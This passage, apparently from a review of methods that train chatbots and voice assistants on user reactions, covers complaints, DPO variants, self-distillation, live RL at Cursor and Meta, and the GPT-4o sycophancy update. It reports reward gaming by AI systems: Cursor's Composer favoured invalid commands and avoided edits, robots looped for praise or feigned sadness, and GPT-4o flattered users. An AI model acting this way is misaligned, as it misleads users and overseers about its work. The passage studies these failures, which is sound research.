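Classifying a complaint only as "negative" discards most of its content. If a user asks for a plot and then asks for the y-axis to be labeled, the second message describes how to improve the plot. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from this content than from the classification alone.

The researchers collected answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. In one version, they gave it only the original request. In another, they added the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers to 20,000 requests. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests, and with a method that uses only the labels of praise or criticism, raising the probability of praised answers and lowering that of criticised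 ones.

The table shows how models trained on WildChat scored on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has long, complicated requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Labels only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
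| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best models on MT-Bench, but worse models on WildBench than hiding it did. The LMSYS data gave the same result on WildBench for both models, though on MT-Bench only Vicuna improved. Much of the overall gain did not come from feedback, since imitating a stronger model's answers to random requests helped a great deal by itself.

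Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose someone asks for a lasagne recipe and then complains that it contains meat. The model learns to give a vegetarian recipe in response to the original request, which didn't mention meat. Such guesses can help when a question is short and vague, but when the user has written a page of detailed instructions, they can lead the model to add something that nobody asked for.

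Another of their results partly supports this. A reward model compared the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS. Given only the original request, it rated the answer written with the complaint in view higher just 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the complaint was included. These answers therefore suited the complaint better than the original request, but even with the complaint included, they were no better than answers written without it. GPT-4o-mini may write worse answers when its prompt contains an old, faulty one.

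### Complaints as bad examples

Wang and colleagues designed their method, DRIFT, to work without answers that users liked, because praise is scarce. For each complaint, DRIFT uses the answer the user complained about as the bad example and a new answer from the model being trained as the good one. The model is given the complaint and an instruction to improve before it writes the new answer.

DRIFT learns from each pair by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻, the loss is

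−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the probabilities count. At the start, both ratios π/π₀ are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad answer half as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. After one pass through the pairs, the model writes new good answers, and the process repeats.

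Wang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The smaller model's score on WildBench rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the larger model's rose from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6% and the larger model's from 36.7% to 48.8%. Such judges tend to favour long answers. After a correction for length, the gains were only 3.0 and 1.8 points, so much of the improvement on that test may come from longer answers.

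A rival method called SPIN, which uses answers that satisfied users as the good examples, lowered the smaller model's WildBench score to 37.9. This doesn't show that praise is useless, because the praised answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, and imitating old answers can harm a newer model whatever users thought of them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained the newer model Qwen3-4B to imitate answers from the same collection, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

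The age of the answers could also explain some of DRIFT's success. Its bad examples came from the same old models, so Qwen2.5 may have gained just by learning not to write like them. Two of Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation. The gains were about as large on another collection that used GPT-4's scores instead of users' complaints, and hiding the complaint while the model wrote its new answer made little difference. Using randomly chosen old answers as the bad examples would show how much users' dissatisfaction contributes.

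### Scoring each token in hindsight

DPO raises or lowers the probability of an answer as a whole. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a way to work out which tokens in the answer a user's follow-up counts against. A language model can often correct its answer after reading a complaint, so their program calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its old answer if it had already seen the user's next message.

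Let x be the conversation up to the answer, y the answer and o the user's follow-up. The learning signal for token i is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The same model produces both terms. The only difference is that the prompt for the first term also contains the follow-up, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. If the follow-up makes a token less likely, the signal is negative and training lowers that token's probability.

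In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The following probabilities are made up to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with the follow-up | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
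| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The complaint leads to no penalty for "YES" and a large one for the comma, where the model should have stopped. The last two tokens receive no penalty in this example because each token's probability depends on the words before it. After "YES, water is", "wet" is the natural next word with or without the complaint. A single −1 for the whole answer would have lowered the probability of "YES" as well.

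The model then changes its policy in the direction

Δθ = α × [A₁ × ∇log π(y₁) + A₂ × ∇log π(y₂) + …]

This is the COACH rule with separate feedback for each token, since ∇log π equals ∇π/π. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. They also show that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply, it increases the reward the user has in mind but never states.

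The note in the prompt matters because the method works only if the model treats the follow-up as advice. If the model merely predicted conversations, a complaint about a long answer could make that answer more likely, since someone who complains about a long answer has probably just received one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones.

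| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations contain feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. A weaker model may be worse at working out what a complaint implies, and this method trains the model using its own interpretation of the feedback.

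These results look better than those of Liu and colleagues, who also used the content of complaints. This may be because self-distillation adjusts the tokens of an existing answer, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate a new one. But the two groups used different models and mostly different tests, so this is only a guess.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. However, the same language model simulated the user and judged the summaries. Real people are also less consistent and often don't explain what they dislike.

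A follow-up on a new topic has little effect. When the user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the signal is close to zero for every token. A change of mind is harder to handle. If a user asks for a formal rewrite of an email, the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the first draft, though the user may have wanted to see a casual version first. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't tell a fair complaint from an attempt to get the model to abandon its safety rules.

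### Agents that learn while people use them

These experiments used old logs or simulated users. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a personal assistant while its owner is using it. The owner types to the assistant, although the paper's subtitle refers to training any agent "simply by talking".

OpenClaw-RL gets two signals from a user's reply, much as Sumers and colleagues separated evaluations from instructions. A judge model votes several times on whether the reply shows that the last answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" produces only this reward. If the reply also contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge rewrites the correction as a short hint. The system then compares the model's token probabilities with and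 without the hint, as in self-distillation.

Vague hints can change the model's predictions in strange ways, so the judge writes several and the system picks the one that changes the model's set of most likely next tokens the least. The system also caps the difference in log probability for any one token, so that one extreme value can't dominate the update.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users who had the assistant work on maths homework. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions the assistant needed before it met the user's wishes from its first answer in three sessions in a row.

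| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes about the user (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than rewards, but learning from hints alone was slowest, probably because many replies don't contain one. Learning from both worked best, but when each user had a separate model, keeping notes about the user and adding them to the prompt worked as well as retraining. The simulated users also had very simple wishes. The teaching assistant was satisfied with any grading of at least 100 tokens, and the system recognised a friendly comment by phrases such as "well done!"

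Some companies already train models on the reactions of real users, including Cursor, which makes a code editor and a programming agent called Composer. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it against standard tests before release. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model learns mostly from reactions to its current version.

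In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often. The second result makes it less likely that complaints fell because annoyed users had stopped replying, since those users would probably not have kept more of the agent's code.

Live training also exposed flaws in the reward. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so training favoured invalid commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, since these never earned a bad reward. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Complaints alone might not have revealed this problem, because a user who answers a polite question doesn't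 sound dissatisfied.

Cursor also trains Tab, its system for suggesting the next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Accepting a suggestion is a clear signal, but it doesn't explain why the user accepted it.

Meta used an even simpler reaction, the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so collecting the training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, would have taken roughly 100 million messages. Examples without a heart counted as 0, whether the user had disliked the answer or just hadn't bothered to react, whereas TAMER learns only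 when the person gives feedback.

Han and colleagues combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts increased their number by 9.7%, and tripling the weight increased it by 28%. The larger weight also lowered helpfulness scores more and made the answers more bubbly. It is unclear whether such a model learns to help people or only to please them.

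### Voice conversations reduced to text

None of these systems takes audio as input. Even a voice assistant often works from a transcript, with a speech recogniser passing text to a language model and another program reading the answer aloud. A *spoken dialogue model* takes in and produces speech directly, so it could in principle learn from a user's tone.

Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is one such model. It listens even while it speaks, so people can interrupt it. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let many people talk to it about whatever they liked, and turned the recordings into more than 150,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They did this in five steps.

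1. They transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio.
2. A language model read the transcripts and picked out Moshi's problematic turns.
3. It suggested a better response for each.
4. A speech synthesiser produced new audio for both sides of the conversation.
5. Moshi learned from the pairs by a version of DPO.

The training improved Moshi's scores by an average of 3.1% on three tests of question answering and 6.9% on two tests of safety. Before the training, Moshi offered tips to a user who wanted to break into a house, and afterwards it declined. In short conversations, people also found the trained versions more coherent, engaging and relevant than the original.

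Tone played no part in this, because the judge received only text. If a user sighed and said "okay", the judge would have received only the word "okay". The synthesised voice that replaced the user's would not reproduce the annoyance in the original either. Even the user's words had only an indirect effect, because the language model classified which turns were bad. The final step also used only the probabilities of the words in Moshi's speech. Wu and colleagues had tried including the probabilities of the sounds, but training became unstable and the results were poor.

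They did keep some information about timing, and Moshi was trained on some pairs that showed when to speak as well as what to say. Timing is useful because an interruption can show where an answer went wrong. If a user cuts in four seconds into a 20-second answer, the last 16 seconds can't have prompted the interruption.

*Voxtral* (2025) describes a speech model whose training also relies on text. The model writes two answers to a spoken conversation, and a reward model ranks them using a transcript instead of the audio. The developers point out that a transcript is enough to judge an answer's meaning, style and factual consistency. This holds for many requests, such as a question about a capital city, but not when the user's voice is the only sign of what they thought of the previous answer. Some newer reward models process sound, but they score the assistant's voice, not the user's.

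More data would not make up for the missing tone if the errors fall mostly on one kind of answer. If users say a resigned "fine" mostly after long explanations, a program that reads transcripts and counts every "fine" as praise will learn to give more long explanations, however many conversations it collects.

A transcript also loses vocal stress, which can show which part of an answer was wrong. A user who says "I asked for the *morning* train" is objecting to the time, while one who says "I asked for the morning *train*" is objecting to being offered a bus. Without italics, the follow-up o would be the same text in both cases, so self-distillation would produce the same signal.

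With a spoken dialogue model, o could be the recording itself. The program could compare the model's token probabilities with and without the user's spoken reply. If the user stressed the word "morning", the comparison might then count against only the departure time. This would depend on how well the model uses tone, and the audio models that Peng and Nuchged tested often made little use of it. If a sigh doesn't affect a model's answers, it wouldn't affect how the model scores its own tokens either. Until models use tone better, a designer could have a separate classifier describe the voice in words, such as "said with a sigh", and add this to the transcript.

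## Rewarding a voice assistant for how it sounds

A designer can base a voice assistant's reward on the user's tone or on the assistant's own. Suppose a user sighs and says "okay" after a long explanation. If the reward depends on the user's tone, the sigh counts against the explanation, and the assistant learns to give shorter ones. If it depends on the assistant's tone, another model scores whether the next reply sounds suitably apologetic, and the assistant can keep giving long explanations. Most recent research on spoken dialogue models rewards the assistant's own voice.

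### Preference pairs chosen by programs

Moshi's developers used a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. When a program rather than a person chooses the better response, researchers call the training *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*.

In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this method with four separate rewards. They started from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversations. At each turn, their model wrote ten text replies and spoke each in ten ways. Programs then selected 165,700 pairs.

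| Reward | What made a response the better one | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | a language model gave its text a high score for coherence and relevance, and it was not repetitive | 51,100 |
| Audio quality | UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural speech sounds to listeners, scored it highest | 32,000 |
| Intelligibility | a speech recogniser's transcript of it was closest to the intended text | 61,000 |
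| Emotional match | its emotion was closest to that of the real person's reply in the recording | 21,600 |

To build an emotion pair, the researchers took the ten spoken versions of a single text reply. A neural network converted each version into a list of numbers describing its emotion, and did the same for the real person's reply at that point in the call. The version most similar to the real reply became the good example and the least similar became the bad one, as long as the difference between them was large enough.

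The text has to be the same in both versions so that the model learns about delivery and not about wording. The log probability of a spoken reply is roughly

log π(reply) ≈ log P(text) + log P(speech | text)

DPO uses the difference between the log probabilities of the two replies. If their text is identical, log P(text) cancels and only the delivery affects the difference. For the pairs about meaning, Arora and colleagues used only log P(text).

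Each result in the table's second row comes from a separate model trained only on that column's reward. For the emotion rank, the researchers ranked five systems on each reply by how closely their emotion matched the real person's, so 1 is best and 3 is average.

| Training | Meaning (0–10) | Audio quality | Word error rate | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
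| One reward | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Each reward, used alone, improved the quality it measured. The gain in meaning was small and came largely from fewer bad replies, as the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. But the model trained on all four rewards matched people's emotions less well than the model trained on none of them, even though the four-reward training included the emotion pairs.

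Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for meaning encourages safe, generic replies, which leave less room for feeling. Emotion pairs also made up only 13% of the data. The audio-quality pairs may also have counteracted the emotion pairs, since the version UTMOS scores highest need not be the one that sounds most like a worried person on the telephone. Training with one reward left out at a time would show which explanation is right.

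All of these scores come from programs, some of which also chose the training pairs. UTMOS both selected the audio-quality pairs and measured the improvement, and the same kind of emotion network did both for emotional match. The gains therefore show that the training worked as intended, but not that listeners would notice a difference.

Copying people's emotions also has a drawback for an assistant, because people are not always kind. In *Self-EmoQ*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose an emotion before writing each reply, and rewarded it partly for choosing the emotion recorded in a dataset. In one example, from the sitcom *Friends*, Joey angrily tells Chandler to stop calling. An assistant in Joey's place would earn this part of the reward by choosing anger. The rest of the reward came from GPT-4o, which scored whether the emotion suited the situation.

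### Replies that fit the user's tone

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded replies that suited the way the user spoke. Its test contains sentences that call for different replies depending on the user's voice, such as "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" The assistant should thank a user who sounds sincere, but apologise to one who sounds sarcastic and ask what was missing.

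In this example, the assistant learns how to reply to a user who sounds sarcastic when praising or criticising it. It does not learn from the remark whether the answers that provoked the sarcasm were good, because the remark does not change their reward.

Programs transcribe both sides of the conversation and describe how they sound, and a language model then rates how well the reply fits, from 1 to 5. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of human experts. An audio model, gpt-audio, rated the audio directly and reached 0.62. Its errors often came from inferring the tone from the words. Yang and colleagues trained a faster reward model to reproduce the language model's ratings and used it to train Kimi-Audio, an existing spoken dialogue model.

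They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model produces several replies to the same message and the training program compares each reply's score with the group's average. If four replies score 2, 2, 4 and 4, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so their advantages (how many standard deviations they are above or below the average) are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then makes the two higher-scoring replies more likely and the other two less likely.

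Kimi-Audio's average score rose from 2.35 to 3.96 after it learned to imitate example replies, and to 4.38 after GRPO. A system that completely ignored the user's tone scored 3.18. Human ratings also supported the improvement. However, when Yang and colleagues compared automatic and human ratings of three existing speech models, the automatic ratings of replies to emotional messages were about a point too high. Because GRPO subtracts the average rating, it would cancel an error that was the same for every reply, but not one that inflated the ratings of a certain kind of reply, such as a soothing one.

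Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChat*, trained Kimi-Audio to write out its reasoning before it speaks. The model first describes how the user sounds, then works out what the user needs, and then chooses a way to respond. A reward model gives the spoken reply a content score from 0 to 5 and a yes-or-no score for whether its tone suits the user's emotional state. The reward for the reply is

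w₁ × content / 5 + w₂ × match

where match is 1 or 0 and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a reply with a content score of 4 earns 0.9 in a suitable tone and 0.4 in an unsuitable one.

The reward model learned from about 200,000 synthetic examples. A language model wrote replies for each score from 0 (dismissive or harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and a speech synthesiser spoke some of them in the wrong tone, such as an excited voice for a sad user. The scores therefore reflect what the programs were instructed to produce, not how listeners judged the replies.

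A separate reward covers the reasoning, and later steps count only if the earlier ones meet a threshold. Suppose the three steps have equal weight and the threshold is 0.6. If the model mistakes an annoyed user for a cheerful one, it might score 0.4 for the first step and 1 for each of the others. A simple average would give it 0.8, but under this rule it earns 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.13. Each step also has its own advantage, so a mistake in the first step lowers the probability of that step's words.

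The reasoning reward made little difference to what the user hears. Adding it to the reward for the reply raised the reasoning score from 7.30 to 8.43 out of 10, but the reply score rose only from 9.23 to 9.26. These scores come from language models whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with human judgements. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements for the reward model used in training.

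### Scoring naturalness and emotional intelligence

Other researchers have built scoring models that they have not yet used to train an assistant. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 11,000 pairs of dialogues, or 200 hours of speech. In most pairs, one dialogue is a recording of real people and the other is a synthetic version with the same words. In the rest, both are synthetic, but one sounds like written text and the other has the fillers and broken sentences of ordinary talk. The model learned to give higher scores to real recordings and conversational wording.

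SDiaReward chose the intended dialogue in 96.7% of new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, recognised conversational wording even better, at 98.8%, but preferred the real recording in only 72.6% of the pairs with identical words. SDiaReward also scored between 90.9% and 98.3% on three speech synthesisers absent from its training data, so it had not just learned to spot the flaws of one synthesiser.

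Human listeners did not always prefer the real recording. Three people judged each of 75 pairs and agreed with the dataset's labels 83.5% of the time. The sample deliberately included 15 pairs that SDiaReward had got wrong, so this figure does not measure how often people agreed with the model. On 20 pairs chosen at random, people agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time. A model that matches 96.7% of the labels would therefore agree with people on about three quarters of pairs, though 20 pairs allow only a rough estimate.

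Lu and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on these scores could exploit features of the recordings instead of improving the conversation. An assistant could also learn to hesitate and say "um" like a real person without getting better at responding to the user.

*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to score something closer to good judgement. Its model grades a reply's emotional intelligence from 1 to 4: 1 for an incoherent or mechanical reply, 2 for one that is factually correct but detached, 3 for one that is empathetic, appropriate and helpful, and 4 for an excellent one. In some of the situations, the assistant should not simply agree. For instance, when a user commits to a plan in a hesitant voice, a good reply invites the user to reconsider.

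EmoS learned from more than 70,000 replies, mostly synthetic, that a language model had written and graded. During training, it received an accuracy reward of 2 points for the exact grade and 0.27 for being one grade off. On about 4,000 test replies of the same kind, it gave the exact grade 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for six graduate students.

EmoS's accuracy fell to 62.9% on 531 replies from YouTube videos, which four experts had graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.3% on these replies, and random guessing would score about 25%. EmoS's 62.9% is a better guide than its earlier, higher score to how it would work as a reward, because an assistant's users are real people. Even this test was easier than everyday use in one respect, because the researchers kept only replies on which at least three of the four experts agreed.

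### Whether the answer was right and the user was helped

A reply can have the right tone and still give bad advice. The EmoS scale has a grade for correct but cold replies, but none for warm replies that are wrong. EchoChat's content score covers whether a reply is supportive, appropriate and coherent, so a reply that gives false reassurance can still meet all three criteria.

One of EchoChat's examples comes close to this. A user in the middle of a presentation is shaking with nerves, then notices the chief executive nodding and thinks it may be going well. EchoChat replies, "you're not 'maybe' doing it—you're doing it". This may be what a nervous speaker wants to hear, but the only evidence that the presentation is going well is that one person nodded.

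The EchoChat researchers had three raters judge the helpfulness of 20 samples from each of six systems, based on whether the reply met the user's needs and improved the user's experience. EchoChat averaged 4.9 out of 5, and Kimi-Audio, the model it was built from, averaged 3.4. This is better evidence than an automatic score for warmth, but the raters could judge only whether the advice seemed helpful, not whether it worked.

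Rewarding style can damage the content in a more basic way. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser that reads lines in character. Too much emphasis on style made its speech less faithful to the text, so the researchers set the reward to zero whenever a transcript contained too many errors. This rule prevents what they call "expressive gibberish", but it would not catch a false statement that is spoken clearly.

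Two experiments checked the quality of answers as well as their tone. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that reward models agreed with people less about how a reply sounded than about what it meant. They therefore applied the reward only to the text of each reply and trained the voice by imitation. The reward's weight depended on how clearly its scores separated good replies from bad ones. For four replies that scored 2, 2, 4 and 4, the weight would be at most 0.2, and imitation would make up the rest. The training improved expressiveness and the quality of answers on tests that included knowledge, reasoning and safety.

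Yang and colleagues tested their trained version of Kimi-Audio on VoiceBench, a set of spoken questions and instructions, and found that it had largely kept its original abilities. They credit the short imitation stage and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When they tried a much longer imitation stage without reinforcement learning, the model began to give short answers even to people who asked for detail, because its training examples had been short.

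Training can therefore improve an assistant's tone without making it noticeably worse at answering questions. But both experiments measured accuracy and emotional fit with separate tests. A more direct test would be to ask the same factual question in a calm voice and a distressed one, and check whether the answer stays correct. This matters because training text chatbots to be warmer has made them less accurate.

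## Learning to please the speaker

When a person's reaction is the reward, training reinforces whatever improves the reaction, even if the work stays the same or gets worse. The reaction depends on what the learner did, how much of it the person saw, how the learner presented it and what mood the person was in. Suppose a robot's owner says "good" after 60% of the tables it clears. Stacking the plates more carefully would raise this to 75%, and so would saying "I hope that's all right" in a sweet voice. Both changes earn the same extra reward, and the sweet voice is probably easier to learn. Recognising the owner's words and tone more accurately wouldn't help, because the owner sincerely says "good" in both cases.

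### Earning praise without finishing

A robot can also keep doing something that earns praise and never finish the job. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). A circuit is a series of actions that brings the robot back to where it started, such as walking in a circle. It is positive if the praise it earns outweighs the criticism.

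Take a robot with a table of word values in which "good" is worth 10. It has to carry a cup into the kitchen, which earns 100 and ends the task. At the kitchen door, it can go in, or it can walk a five-step loop outside. Its friendly teacher says "good" each time it sets off towards the kitchen again. If the first "good" comes at once and the discount factor is 0.99, endless looping is worth

10 + 10 × 0.99⁵ + 10 × 0.99¹⁰ + … = 10 / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 204

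This is about twice the value of going in. The teacher says "good" to encourage the learner to finish, but finishing would end the praise.

A lower discount factor makes the later "good"s count for less.

| Discount factor | Looping | Going in now | Reaching the kitchen after 20 silent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 204 | 100 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 100 | 12 |
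| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Going in is worth more than looping when the discount factor is below about 0.979. But a lower discount factor also shrinks the value of a distant goal. The last column is for a robot that is 20 steps from the kitchen and whose teacher says nothing on the way. If this robot can find a loop that earns a "good" every five steps, no discount factor makes the trip worthwhile. The teacher therefore has to praise the route as well, and with a discount factor of 0 she has to "micromanage" every step, as Knox and Stone put it. A far-sighted robot only needs to learn where the kitchen is, and can then find another way when something blocks the corridor, or a shorter way than its teacher knew.

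Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had nearly all chosen short-sighted learners without discussing why. Researchers usually pair hand-written rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 or more. The program that taught Sophie to bake used 0.75, TAMER used 0, and the robot with the list of word values used 0.9.

In the earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone tested whether praise could explain this pattern. They rewarded each of 19 new learners using a different model of human feedback, which TAMER had learned while people trained a simulated car to rock its way up a steep hill. All 19 learners ended with the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0.

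The people in that test had trained short-sighted learners, and might have commented differently on a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train a simulated robot to find its way across a small grid. Each robot already used one of five discount factors. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robots succeeded. Most people with a robot at 0.99 or 1 adapted by giving more punishment than reward. One trainer, whose robot used 0.9, reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a positive circuit, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

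Trainers are unlikely to avoid positive circuits just by being careful. In two other experiments that Knox and Stone examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris players couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Knox and Stone also tried removing the end of the task, so that a robot that reached the goal went straight back to the start and could earn more. In the kitchen example, 20 steps of looping earn 40 points, while a 20-step delivery with the same praise earns 140 and is followed by another delivery. With this change, people successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99. Positive feedback still caused problems for robots that mainly updated their estimates for nearby positions, as many common learning methods do. A household robot would also need a safeguard against making work for itself, such as carrying the same cup out and in again.

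Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to loop, because when the robot leaves a praised position, it loses the points it gained by reaching it. Looping and going in then differ only in the 100 points for the kitchen. As a result, remarks can speed up learning but can't change which behaviour is best. This is suitable if the robot's designer has already written down the right goal, but not if the owner's remarks are the only information about where she wants the cup.

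### Changing the teacher

A learner can also get more favourable remarks by influencing the speaker. The robot Kismet looked sad when it recognised a scolding, to show that it had understood. Breazeal and Aryananda found that people who had scolded it felt guilty when they saw this, and one apologised to it throughout. Kismet's designers had programmed the sad expression, but a robot that chose its expressions to maximise reward might learn to look sad to avoid criticism.

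Suppose a teacher criticises 80% of a robot's mistakes, but only 40% if it looks sad after making them. If criticism counts as −1, the average reward for a mistake is −0.8 with a neutral face and −0.4 with a sad one. Looking sad halves the average penalty without preventing any mistakes, and it removes half of the criticism the robot could have learned from.

Robots can also get better teaching by expressing emotion. In *Robots That Express Emotion Elicit Better Human Teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) asked people to demonstrate dances to a robot. After each demonstration the robot received a score, and the person chose whether to show it the dance again. The researchers fixed the robot's dancing and scores in advance, so only its spoken reactions to the scores differed. People gave more demonstrations, and more accurate ones, when these reactions suited the scores than when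 they were often inappropriate or apathetic.

The appropriate reactions gave people correct information about how the robot was doing, whereas Kismet's sad face mainly made people feel sorry for it. Leyzberg and colleagues studied demonstrations, not praise and criticism, and their robot wasn't really learning. Still, their result suggests that designers should tie a robot's expressions to a measure of its performance and not let the reward change those expressions.

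### The GPT-4o update

Training can change both how a chat assistant answers and what it says. *Sycophancy* means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

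OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how an extra signal can lead to flattery being rewarded over frankness. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 30% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

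OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. This trial was unlikely to expose sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

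How much the ratings contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings.

### Users who are easy to win over

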